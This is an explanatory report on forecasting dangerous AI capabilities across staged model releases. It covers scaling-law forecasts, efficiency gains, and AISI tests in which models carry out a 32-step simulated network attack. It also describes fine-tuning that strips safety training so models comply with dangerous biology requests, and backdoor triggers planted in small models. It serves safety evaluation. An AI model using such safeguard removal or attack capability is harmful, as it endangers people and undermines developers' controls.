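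An attack is harder to break into steps than a sum. Edit distance works for arithmetic because every question has one known answer. But many different programs might exploit the same software flaw, and a program that differs from a working one by a single token may be useless. Testers can instead give credit for milestones, such as finding the flaw, crashing the program and taking control of it. Separate scores are useful because these skills can improve at very different rates. GLM-5.3, for example, improved on GLM-5.2 far more at building working attacks than at finding flaws.

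A model's average success rate across milestones can hide the one that limits the whole attack. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a model succeeds 95 per cent of the time on nine of them but only 2 per cent of the time on the tenth. If the steps are independent, the whole attack works about 1.3 per cent of the time. If the next model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on the tenth step and performs the same on the others, the attack works about 50 per cent of the time, although the average success rate per step has risen only from 86 to 94 per cent.

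The developer therefore needs to find the weakest step and track it separately. If the score on that step is already rising from one model to the next, the developer can extrapolate the trend. If the score has stayed at chance, as exam scores did in Du and colleagues' models until the loss fell to 2.2, even a continuous measure may give no warning of when it will improve. But an attacker who can do the weak step by hand would already succeed 63 per cent of the time with the earlier model.

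## Forecasting a large model from many smaller ones

A developer that has published three or four models has only three or four data points to fit a trend to, and on a hard task most of them may be zero. Other developers have published hundreds of models, which a forecast could also use if there were a common scale for models that different companies trained in different ways.

### A common scale

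Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, built such a scale from public benchmark scores. An observational scaling law is fitted across many existing families of models, whereas an ordinary scaling law describes one family, whose models share a design and differ mainly in size. Training compute alone doesn't work as the common scale, because some developers get far more capability from the same amount of compute than others. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, took almost seven times as much compute to train as Alibaba's Qwen1.5-4B, yet it scored 31 per cent on the MMLU exam, compared with 57 per cent for the smaller model.

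The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect simple scores. Ruan and colleagues took 77 models from 21 families and their results on eight common benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and a few other skills.
2. Reduce them to a few numbers. A principal component is a weighted sum of the scores, with the weights chosen to capture as much as possible of the variation between models. The first component, a kind of overall average, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation. The first three together accounted for about 97 per cent.
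3. Relate the components to compute. Within each family, the first component rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same amount. The lines differed from family to family.
4. Fit the hard task. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's three components, its expected accuracy is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃)).

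This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts near zero, climbs and levels off near 100 per cent. The fit chooses a and the three b's. To make the result easier to read, Ruan and colleagues converted each model's position on the curve into the compute that a Llama 2 model would have needed to do equally well. (Llama 2 is a family of open-weight models from Meta.)

### What the curves predicted

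To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and compared the forecasts with the results of the other 30. They split the models by training compute, setting the cutoff at the 8.4 × 10²² operations used for Llama-2-7B, the smallest Llama 2 model. The largest held-out model used 75 times as much compute.

Ruan and colleagues chose four tasks from Wei and colleagues' examples of emergent abilities: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its original value because so many models below it were already close to perfect. On all four tasks, the curves predicted the rise in accuracy well, even though they were based on models that mostly did poorly. Ruan and colleagues also moved the cutoff up and down to see how much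 the error depended on it. In seven of eight such comparisons, the three components gave much smaller errors overall than training compute or model size.

They published the fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including a Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters. The curves still gave reasonable forecasts. The forecasts were less accurate for a test of writing words in the phonetic alphabet, possibly because none of the eight benchmarks measures anything similar.

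To forecast agent performance, Ruan and colleagues used two collections of multi-step tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and held out the top tenth of the models, which included GPT-4 on both and Claude 2 on AgentBench. The forecasts, which weighted programming skill most heavily, were close to the actual scores. But fewer than 30 models had agent scores, so the test depends on two or three held-out models. When they held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench, the forecasts were somewhat too low, which is the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

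The forecast for GPT-4 also relied on GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests. To forecast a model it hasn't trained yet, a developer must first predict the model's scores on those tests from the planned compute and then use them to predict its performance on the hard task, and each prediction adds error.

A smooth curve can still be very steep. The table shows accuracy on two of the tasks, calculated from the coefficients Ruan and colleagues published. Each row has four times the compute of the one above.

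| Compute of an equally capable Llama 2 model | Three-digit subtraction | Questions in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25 × 10²¹ | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 2.1 × 10²² | 16% | 0.5% |
| 8.4 × 10²² (Llama-2-7B) | 84% | 1.9% |
| 3.4 × 10²³ | 99% | 7% |

Models go from almost never subtracting correctly to mostly subtracting correctly in two steps. If the task were harmful and the developer quadrupled its compute at each step, a forecast would be useful only if the developer made it before releasing the third model.

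### Why some models must already succeed

The fit for the Persian questions implies that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about ten. Suppose a harmful task has the same slope, but nobody knows how much compute a model needs before its score begins to climb. The table shows three possible curves for a series of models and the chance that the two smallest would both score zero on a test of 100 questions.

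| Relative compute | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Chance of two zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early climb | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9% | 50% | 33% |
| Middle | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9% | 90% |
| Late climb | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 99% |

A developer that has tested only the two smallest models and seen no successes from either can't rule out any of these curves. The largest model might succeed 1 per cent of the time or half the time. The two results favour the curves that climb later, but only by a factor of three or less.

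Testing the third model would help a great deal. If it got 9 questions out of 100 right, the early curve would be by far the best fit. But the model's true success rate could still be anywhere from about 5 to 16 per cent, so the forecast for the largest model would be between 34 and 66 per cent, even if the developer knew the slope exactly.

Ruan and colleagues ran into this problem. Their intervals were wider for the Persian questions, where few of the models used for fitting scored better than chance. For harder benchmarks, they picked only those on which some open model already did reasonably well, and they set the cutoffs so that enough such models fell below them. An observational scaling law can therefore predict how fast an ability will grow once a few models have begun to show it, but it provides very little information about an ability that no model has yet shown.

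### Counting very rare successes

One response is to measure the weak models more finely. A test with one attempt per question can't distinguish a success rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.001 per cent. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) let a model keep trying each problem until it had succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. They estimated its success rate by dividing the number of successes by the number of attempts. A model that first succeeds on attempt 20,000 gets a rate of 0.005 per cent, where an ordinary test would record a zero. Each estimate is rough because a success can come early or late by luck, but averaging over many problems reduces the noise.

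They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used those up to 1.5 billion to forecast the largest. For a model with N parameters they assumed a success rate of

e^(−cN^(−α)),

which follows if the loss on the correct answer falls as a power law, as in the mirage argument. Fitting this curve separately to each problem worked better than fitting one curve to a whole test in three cases out of four, because easy problems reach 100 per cent while hard ones are still close to zero.

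In the most accurate forecast, the 2.4-billion-parameter model in the first series succeeded in 5.990 per cent of its attempts at programming problems, against a forecast of 5.987 per cent. In the second series the forecast was 3 per cent too high in relative terms, and on a task of guessing film titles from emojis it was 19 per cent too high. These errors are small, given that an ordinary test could barely detect such low success rates. But the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest, and about 2.6 times the training compute. Hu and colleagues did not test the method on models of 10 billion parameters or more.

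The paper also reports tasks that its formula doesn't fit. On five of eight tasks that require a model to pick up an odd pattern from examples in the prompt, models improved faster than the formula allows, and the improvement sped up as the models grew. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed even after 100,000 attempts. A developer that applied the formula to a task like the first five would underestimate how well its next model would do.

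The usual explanation for sudden gains, that a task has many steps that must all succeed, doesn't account for this acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows the formula, the whole chain improves more and more slowly relative to the formula, because the hardest step increasingly limits the result. They suggested that the models contain several mechanisms for the same task and that a better one takes over at larger sizes. They acknowledged that their only evidence for this was a good fit.

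Repeated sampling doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because lucky guesses hide the small improvements. It also requires an automatic check of every attempt. A computer can check whether a program written to break into a system works, but not whether a laboratory procedure would.

When a check exists, an attacker can use it too. If each attempt costs one cent, a model that succeeds once in 20,000 tries produces a working attack for about $200. The developer has then found a capability that attackers can already use, as well as the start of a trend.

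### Fine-tuning small models to see ahead

A model may fail at a task when it sees only a few examples in its prompt and succeed after further training on that task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this to forecast when untuned models would begin to succeed. They assumed that a model's score stays at the level of guessing, B, until its pre-training loss L falls to some value E, and then rises in a straight line:

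score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

Fine-tuning raised E, so weaker models started to succeed, and more training examples raised it further. Snell and colleagues measured this shift with different numbers of examples and fitted a curve to it. They then extended the curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt to forecast E for models without fine-tuning.

They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, using copies saved at intervals during training. They fitted the curve only to the smallest model, which scored at or very near chance on four tests, and forecast the point at which the larger models began to improve. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss, their standard for success. They also left out later copies of the small model to see how early they could make a forecast.

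| Test | How far ahead the method could see, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

On GSM8K, one forecast made with an intermediate amount of training narrowly failed although an earlier one had succeeded, so even these distances are approximate.

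An error of 0.1 in the loss can also cause a large error in the predicted model size. Snell and colleagues applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 per cent. They forecast that the family would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no model of that size to check the forecast against. The loss at which they expected improvement to start was only 0.15 below that of the 70-billion model, so an error of 0.1 would change the predicted size by a factor of two or three.

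Fine-tuning gives a developer a warning that observing untuned models wouldn't. It also shows what outsiders could do with the small model if its weights were public, since some of the fine-tuning sets had only a few hundred examples. A developer that can bring out a harmful ability this way therefore has to reconsider releasing the small model too. A failure to bring out the ability is less reassuring, because Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. A fine-tuned small agent might fail at a task that the next model can do.

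In 2023, OpenAI reported a forecast across a much larger gap in compute, saying it had predicted GPT-4's performance on programming problems from far smaller training runs. Snell and colleagues say GPT-4 used 1,000 times as much compute as those runs, while Hu and colleagues say it used more than 10,000 times as much. The larger figure probably refers to the forecast of pre-training loss, which is easier to predict. According to Hu and colleagues, OpenAI did not disclose its method and acknowledged that it still could not predict some abilities.

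GPT-4's programming score was also easier to forecast. Snell and colleagues describe the ability as one that had already emerged, meaning that the small models could solve some of the problems. Their own method can forecast an ability before it emerges, but only for models trained with up to two to four times as much compute. A developer planning a tenfold increase in compute between stages would exceed the range of all four of their tests.

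### How often progress is regular

The studies described so far mostly report successful forecasts. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined all 46 tests from an earlier scaling study and found that scores on only 18 (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as pre-training loss fell. On each of the other 28, larger models did worse, scores rose and fell, scores were too noisy to extrapolate, there was no trend, or scores rose suddenly.

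The count of 28 irregular tests depends on how researchers set up their experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tests that two projects had both used. On CommonsenseQA, one project's models improved along a smooth curve, while the other's scores rose and fell. The projects differed in the models' design, the prompts and the number of answers to choose from. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project found no trend because its models were too similar in loss, but a trend appeared in the other project, whose models covered a wider range of losses. Some of the 28 tests might therefore look regular with a better choice of models. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may help in general.

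Lourie and colleagues used only the loss to make predictions. Their result is compatible with the successes of Ruan and colleagues, who studied only about a dozen tasks and predicted each one from several benchmark scores. Still, a developer would need to know in advance whether a new harmful task will follow a regular trend, and a clean trend on one version of a test doesn't guarantee a clean trend on another.

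Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is especially hard to forecast. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, mentions later work by Schaeffer and colleagues that traces the difficulty to the incorrect answers, whose probabilities can also change as a model grows. Suppose a small model gives 5 per cent probability to the right option and 4 per cent to the most probable wrong one, with the rest spread over words that aren't answers. A larger model has learned to pick one of the options, and gives them 20 and 25 per cent. The loss on the right answer has fallen from 3.0 to 1.6, but the larger model gets the question wrong. A forecast of accuracy would have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well.

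All forecasts based on loss assume that loss changes smoothly. It does for ordinary text, where a model learns thousands of things at once, but it may not for a single skill. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, 2025) trained small models on one task at a time, such as adding binary numbers or searching a network. On six of ten tasks, the loss stayed flat or fell slowly over a wide range of compute and then dropped quickly. For addition, it hardly moved before falling almost to zero. Since loss is a continuous measure, the mirage argument can't explain these sudden drops.

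Naidu and colleagues did find signs of progress inside the models before the loss on addition fell. They could already tell whether the model was keeping track of the digit to carry. In a model that had mastered the task, deleting this information raised the loss from almost nothing to about 0.03. In principle, a developer could look for similar signs of a dangerous skill, but it would need to know which intermediate results to look for, and these are much clearer for addition than for planning an attack.

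The small models may also be a poor basis for a trend because of how their developers trained them. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. They fitted scaling laws for the loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law, and with 16 they couldn't estimate it reliably. They got an accurate one only with 256. Smaller models were far more sensitive to the settings than larger ones. If a developer tunes its small model carelessly, the model will be weaker than it should be, and a trend drawn through it will be wrong. Lourie and colleagues warn that even with careful tuning, small errors add up when researchers extrapolate the loss to larger models.

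### From benchmark scores to harm

None of these forecasts covered a harmful task. To forecast one, a developer needs a test that is a proxy for the harm, and scores on it from many models, some of which already succeed at least occasionally. Tests of building software exploits come close to being such a proxy, because the model has to do much of what an attacker would do. For biological misuse, the easiest tests to run on dozens of models are written questions, and only experiments with people can show whether higher scores mean more uplift.

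The stand-in also has to depend on the same skills as the harm. Ruan and colleagues' curves were less accurate for phonetic spelling, which their benchmarks didn't cover. A forecast based on general knowledge and programming could similarly miss an attack that depends on deceiving a person over several weeks. The developer might not discover this until after release, because the forecast could fit every test the developer had run.

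Another problem is that the strongest agents in the study, GPT-4 and Claude 2, date from 2023. Today's reasoning models rely on fine-tuning and heavy computation at the time of answering, and Ruan and colleagues noted that they had not extended their approach to either. A method based on pre-training loss can't account for the effects of these techniques. For example, it would have missed GLM-5.3's gains in building exploits, because they came from later training.

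These methods also rely mostly on information from models unrelated to the developer's own release. Ruan and colleagues tried forecasting from the compute of a single model family and found that they typically needed at least five models, more than the four in OpenAI's whole GPT-2 series. Even then, for each of the two families they tried, the forecast was accurate on one task and poor on another.

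The choice of models mattered more than their number. When Ruan and colleagues selected 12 models to cover a wide range of abilities, the forecasts were almost as good as with all 47. Forecasts from 20 models picked at random were much worse. A new release stage would therefore add little to the fit if its model closely resembled those already available. A developer can also make the forecast without publishing anything, by testing its own unreleased models alongside other companies' models.

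Once the larger model exists, testing it directly on the harmful task is usually better than predicting the result. A forecast is most useful before training begins, when the developer is deciding how much larger to make the next model, or when the real test is too slow or expensive to run on every model. Even then, the developer has to know what success rate would make an attack worthwhile to an attacker. If that rate were 50 per cent, a forecast of 34 to 66 per cent would not show whether the next model would reach it.

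## Why parameter count has become a poor measure of a stage

OpenAI built the four GPT-2 models to one design and trained them on the same web pages, so parameter count was a fair guide to each one's capability. Size is still informative within a family like that. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a newsletter post by tmychow, draws a trend relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores through eight Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released over eight months of 2024. The trend also gave a reasonable forecast for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.5.

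Parameter count can be badly misleading when comparing models from different families or years. In July 2025, the Korean company LG released a version of EXAONE 4.0 with 1.2 billion parameters, fewer than the largest GPT-2. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post from the technical governance team at MIRI, puts it in the same band of capability as Llama 3.1-405B, which is over 300 times its size and only a year older. The band starts at 25 points on an index of ten benchmarks, and the original GPT-4 scored 21.5. The index favours recent models, because several of its tests cover uses that few developers trained for in 2023. Even so, a developer who called the 1.2-billion-parameter model a "small first stage" because GPT-2 was that size would be underestimating its capability.

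### More capability from fewer parameters

One cause is the amount of training text. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, starts from a scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, the pre-training loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the loss that no model can get below, and the other two terms are the errors due to having too few parameters and too little text. A developer can therefore make up for fewer parameters with more text, up to a point. Suppose that α and β are both 1/3 and that the two errors are equal to begin with. A model half the size then reaches the same loss with about 2.5 times as much text, which takes 23 per cent more compute. A model a quarter of the size needs 14 times as much text and 3.6 times the compute. At an eighth of the size, no amount of text is enough.

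Before 2022, developers mostly added parameters without adding training text in proportion. DeepMind's Chinchilla then beat Gopher with a quarter of its parameters and over four times as much text, for about the same compute. The best ratio for a given training budget seemed to be about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers have since trained small models at far higher ratios, because smaller models cost less to run and the savings can cover the cost of longer training.

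Son and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B did better on their Korean reasoning test than EXAONE3.5-32B, an earlier LG model more than twice its size. They concluded that this was because Alibaba had trained its model on three times as many tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the smaller model was trained with about 1.3 times as much compute. The two companies' data and methods also differed, so the number of tokens may not explain the whole result.

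Distillation is another way to make a small model more capable. The developer trains it to reproduce the outputs of a larger model, the teacher, because these are often easier to learn from than raw text. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives DistilBERT as an early example. It kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. If a developer distils its first stage from the model it plans to publish next, the small model will resemble the large one more closely but will also be more dangerous for its size.

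Parameter count has become ambiguous because many models are now mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks (the experts) and use only a few of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time. The MIRI post compares it with Qwen2.5-72B, an ordinary Alibaba model that uses all 72 billion of its parameters for every token. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on benchmarks. Its compute implies that it was trained on around 40 trillion tokens, or more than 1,000 for each of its 30 billion parameters.

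Most of Qwen3-30B-A3B's lead seems to have come after pre-training. The two models' base versions, which had only been pre-trained, scored about the same on a different set of benchmarks. The finished Qwen3 model was clearly ahead because it was a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely.

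Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these methods cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about ten, though this rough figure depends on the benchmark. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, and had put its effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model.

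GPT-5 was nevertheless much more capable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The difference is about as much as the best models had been gaining each year. Ranking the two by training compute would probably have put them in the wrong order. Epoch AI thought this was a temporary exception and expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs for GPT-6, because reinforcement learning would soon take up much of the compute budget.

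A model's performance also depends on how much compute it uses to answer. On Son and colleagues' test, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 averaged 45 per cent and its GPT-4o averaged 30, but the two had also been trained differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a cleaner example because the same model, with the same number of parameters, can answer with or without a long chain of thought. A reader of the MIRI post pointed out that it scores 50 on the index with reasoning and 41 without.

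### How quickly the compute requirement falls

Researchers often summarise these improvements as a yearly efficiency gain, the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Multiplying a model's actual training compute by the accumulated gain gives its effective compute, which makes models from different years comparable.

Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues puts it at 3 times a year and covers only pre-training. Epoch AI later used updated data to calculate a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 64 for that estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that imply the requirement halves every six to eight months, a gain of 3 to 4 times a year. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues found a gain of 6 times a year by its main method, 10 by another and 20 by a third. The Epoch AI post offers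 a guess of 10, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, and its author says the guess might change from day to day. Tadepalli (2026) found in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates still differed by a factor of ten.

MIRI's estimate is among the highest. For each level of the benchmark index, the author tracked the least compute any model had used to reach that level and measured how fast it fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across levels was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was about 60. The rates for single levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000, and some were based on only two models. A critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the result by setting the starting points too high. Without them, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

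Some of the critic's other objections are harder to answer. Developers of newer models may have tuned them to the benchmarks, and reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute for each answer. Both make the fall look steeper than it is. Still, the critic agreed that 3 times a year was too low for this measure, and MIRI's author settled on an overall estimate of 20, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

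MIRI measured what it calls "catch-up" progress, or how soon a capability that someone has already reached becomes available for less compute. This includes gains from distilling from, or copying, earlier models that had the capability. The measurement doesn't show how fast the best models would improve if compute stayed fixed. Catch-up is the more relevant measure for staged release because it determines when a small model will be able to do what only a large one could do before.

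Suppose a misuse currently requires a model trained with 10²⁵ operations. If the compute required falls by a factor of 3 each year, 10²³ operations will be enough in a little over four years. At a factor of 10 it would take two years, and at a factor of 60, less than 14 months. A developer who publishes a model of the same size and training compute every year could therefore eventually publish one capable of the misuse without ever publishing a larger model. The estimates are too far apart to say when. In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects most capabilities of the best models to be widely available in less than a year, through open models that can run on a personal computer.

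The gain also depends on scale, which a single yearly figure doesn't show. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a modern Transformer, the type of network used in GPT models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer needed about a sixth of the compute for the same loss at 10¹⁵ operations, and about a twenty-sixth at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated over five orders of magnitude to 10²³ operations, the trend implies a gain of more than 20,000 times. The paper attributes nearly all the progress it measured to the switch to Transformers and the rebalancing of parameters and text after Chinchilla.

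If gains do grow with scale, a new training method that hardly improves a small model could greatly improve a large one. The Epoch AI post suggests that training for reasoning would have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2, but became very important for models on the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. A developer might see little benefit from a method at an early stage, then apply it to a later one and get a far larger jump than the difference in parameters would suggest.

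### Gains after release

People can also make a published model more capable without waiting for the developer's next release. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, further trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1. Meta had not published a reasoning model, but anyone could now download one built on Meta's weights.

Epoch AI's post includes a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues that a single improvement made after pre-training was usually worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. Even the low end of that range is a larger change than the last step of the GPT-2 release, which doubled the number of parameters. Developers now apply many such improvements before they publish, which should leave fewer for outsiders to find, but outsiders can still apply techniques invented after the release.

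Some improvements don't change a model's weights. A program that catches errors and lets the model retry failed steps can make the model far more likely to finish a long task. Letting a model reason for longer also helps, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but makes each attempt more expensive. The added cost matters to a spammer who sends millions of messages but hardly matters to someone who needs one working attack on a computer system. The MIRI post cites research in which AI models produced such attacks for about $24 each.

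A model can therefore pass the usefulness threshold months after its release. Suppose it scores 41 at release and 50 after people learn to get more out of it, and some misuse requires 45. Even the best monitoring would find no misuse of that kind in the first months. If the developer released the next stage because of that record, it would be releasing a stronger model just as the earlier one was becoming useful to attackers.

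### Models with and without their safeguards

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safety training, which affects what a developer can learn from tests of its own models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) presents software for measuring how much more dangerous a model becomes when someone removes that training.

The researchers tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. For biology, they multiplied the share of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge that a model answered correctly by the share of 283 dangerous requests that it complied with. They then fine-tuned each model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers and measured both shares again. The table shows the products, calculated from their published results.

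| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama, 405 billion | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
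| Qwen, 32 billion | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow, which is true overall in both families, though the gap narrows slightly at one step in each. A developer who tested only the original Llama models would have seen almost no danger at any size except 70 billion parameters, while the fine-tuned versions became steadily more dangerous with size.

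In the Qwen family, the gap in compliance between the original and fine-tuned models widens with size, much of it because the larger original complied with fewer dangerous requests, rather than because of greater capability. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model complied with 75 per cent of them, so there was little safety training to remove, while the original 72-billion-parameter model complied with 21 per cent. That lower score accounts for more than half of the increase in the gap, and the higher score of the larger fine-tuned model accounts for the rest.

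For staged release, the scores after fine-tuning are more useful than the gap, because attackers can choose the fine-tuned version. These scores rise fairly smoothly with model size, which suggests that a developer could learn something about a larger model by removing the safeguards from a smaller one. But they also show that size is a poor way to compare models from different families. The original Qwen model with 72 billion parameters answered 84 per cent of the biology questions correctly, and the Llama model with 405 billion answered 85 per cent.

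The scores are only a proxy for danger. The biology questions were harmless, and a model may know such facts without being able to give sound instructions for a dangerous task. Guessing would get 25 per cent of the questions right, so a model that knew nothing but complied with every request would score 0.25. The scores also leave out how much fine-tuning degrades the quality of answers. On general trivia, quality fell from 80 to 58 per cent for the smallest Llama model, but only from 97 to 92 per cent for the largest. The fine-tuned small models may therefore be less useful to an attacker than the table suggests. Dombrowski and colleagues add that they studied only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning.

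### Small relatives of a large model

Some researchers argue that small models are a good guide to large ones if developers make them for that purpose. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring any laboratory that releases a leading model to also publish an "analog", a small model of similar design trained on the same data and distilled from the large one. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 per cent of the large model's parameters and be published one to three months later. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, or about 0.1 per cent of the cost of training a leading model.

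Their case rests on evidence that safety methods developed on small models also work on larger ones. Much of it concerns steering vectors, sets of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. One study they cite, by Oozeer and colleagues, found a vector that suppressed a hidden trigger for bad behaviour planted in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The vector, once translated for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, cut the trigger's success rate in them from nearly 100 per cent to under 5. In another, by Lee and colleagues, a vector from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 reduced toxic language in the 1.5-billion-parameter version by 20 to 25 per cent, as much as it had in the smaller model.

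These results are encouraging for defenders, but the models were much closer in size than an analog and its parent would be. The largest difference in the steering experiments was eightfold, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, while the proposal would make the large model 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour which appears only in the largest models might not show up in analogs, and that research on this kind of transfer is at an early stage. They also cite Schaeffer and colleagues as evidence that capabilities grow predictably, but Schaeffer and colleagues' mirage argument did not establish that.

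Even if defences transfer reliably, harm may not be predictable. A researcher who moves a steering vector to a larger model can test it there and correct it if it fails. The method also starts from something the small model already does, such as responding to a trigger or using toxic language. If a small model can't plan an attack, there is no such behaviour to study, and people's failure to misuse it is little evidence of whether a larger model could plan one.

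The proposal was not meant to provide that kind of forecast. The analog comes out after the large model is already in use, and Upadhyay and colleagues count its weakness as a safeguard because it limits what people can do with it. For quality-gated misuse, the analog may therefore be too weak to be useful even when its parent is not. An analog could still help a developer that has not yet published the parent's weights, because outsiders could use it to develop tests and defences for the developer to try on the parent. Steering vectors would protect the parent only while the developer hosted it, since anyone who downloaded the weights could run the model without them.

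## Tests of harmful tasks on successive model generations

A model's size is a poor guide to what it can do, but testers can give each new model a harmful task and see how far it gets. In computer security, they have now tested enough models to compare successive generations, and success rates on some tasks rose very sharply from one generation to the next.

The fullest record of such tests comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models, often before release. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

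### A simulated attack with 32 steps

Many security tests cover one skill at a time. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". To test whether models could combine such skills, AISI built a cyber range, a network of practice machines, called The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and would take a person about 20 hours. The aim is to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the steps are grouped into nine milestones, so testers can give partial credit for an unfinished attack.

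Each model worked alone and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt to read, reason and try commands. Models got further with larger token budgets, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit.

The range was easy in other ways. The models started with access to the network, which had no active defenders or defensive software. They also were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company.

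Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed an average of 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished the attack. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, 38 per cent more, and finished the attack in three of ten attempts.

The three complete attacks account for most of the rise in the average. They contributed 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed in all, so its other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's average. One explanation is that a few hard steps stopped most attempts by both models, and Mythos Preview sometimes got past them.

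If all 32 steps had been equally hard and each attempt had ended at its first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would have finished a little over one attempt in five. Opus 4.6 finished a smaller share, probably because some steps were harder than others. Its average still gave testers some reason to expect complete attacks soon, which they would not have had if they had known only that no model had ever finished.

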